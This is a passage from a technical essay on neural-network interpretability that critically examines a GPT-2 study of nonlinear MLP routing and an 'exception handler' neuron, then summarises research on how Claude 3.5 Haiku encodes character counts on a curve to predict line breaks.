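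For each layer, he fitted the best linear approximation to the MLP and measured how far the real output differed from it. A large difference means that the MLP processes the token in a strongly nonlinear way. He then tried to use eight neurons to predict which tokens were in the top quarter by this measure. One predictor received the neurons' exact activations, and the other received only whether each activation was above 0.1.

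| Prediction from eight neurons | On or off only | Exact activations |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token in the most nonlinear quarter? (accuracy) | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| How large is the MLP's output? (R²) | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Balogh concludes that on-off patterns preserve the routing decision, while exact activations carry more information about the amount of processing. The first row supports a weaker conclusion. Only a quarter of the tokens are "yes" cases, so always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time. Both versions beat that by only about four points, so a difference between them would be hard to detect. Balogh also created the yes-or-no question by splitting a graded measure at its top quarter, so the result doesn't show that the network itself makes a cut there.

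Balogh also describes one neuron, number 2123, as an exception handler that is active mostly when seven other neurons are not. The table groups tokens by how many of the seven are active. The last column gives the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, when he removed the whole MLP's output for those tokens.

| Active neurons out of seven | Neuron 2123 active | Size of the MLP's output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
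|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 194.1 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 155.5 | 32.6% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 102.4 | 26.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 82.3 | 17.6% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 70.0 | 10.1% |

This pattern comes from training, as it was missing from a network with random weights. None of 1,000 random choices of similar neurons gave as strong a gradient. But every column changes step by step, which looks more like a tally than a switch between two modes. Balogh reports that neuron 2123 and each of the seven are 93% to 98% mutually exclusive, counting only tokens where at least one of the two is active. These figures are high partly because the seven neurons are active so often. From his counts, one of the seven is still active on about a third of the tokens that activate neuron 2123, compared with the 78% expected by chance.

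Removing neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so the neuron reflects the layer's behavior but doesn't control it. The pattern also did not appear clearly in GPT-2 Medium and Large. Balogh suggests that small networks may need sharp switching because they have fewer neurons. But he checked the same neuron numbers in the larger models, where they refer to unrelated neurons, so the comparison can't show whether similar patterns exist there.

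### A character count on a curve

Line breaking is the clearest example of a yes-or-no decision that depends on a graded quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, predicts where lines end in fixed-width text. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "aluminum", the line would reach 51 characters, including the space before the word, so the correct prediction is a line break. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit, because it brings the line to only 46.

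The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute the character count. Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in these averages. Ten sparse features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them.

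The researchers tested whether the model uses this curve. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the part of the activations that encodes 42 characters with the average for other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

Attention heads later compare the count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. The model then encodes the remaining room and the length of the planned next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single linear boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

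The ten features together encode one continuous quantity, although each alone could look like a discrete condition such as "between 35 and 55 characters into the line". A sparse unit in a chess network that is active for some threats and inactive for others could likewise be part of a group that encodes a continuous quantity.

The line-break example also shows why a plateau in the output doesn't reveal how the model encodes the quantity being changed. Suppose we moved the encoded count gradually from 30 to 48 with "aluminum" as the planned word. With its space, the word takes nine characters, so it fits on the line up to a count of 41. A model that does the task well should therefore give a line break a low probability until about 41 and a high one afterwards. The output would have two flat parts and a sharp step, even though the activations we moved encode the count without a step. To find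 where the step arises, we would have to record the curve at each later layer, as Shinkle and Heimersheim did in GPT-2.
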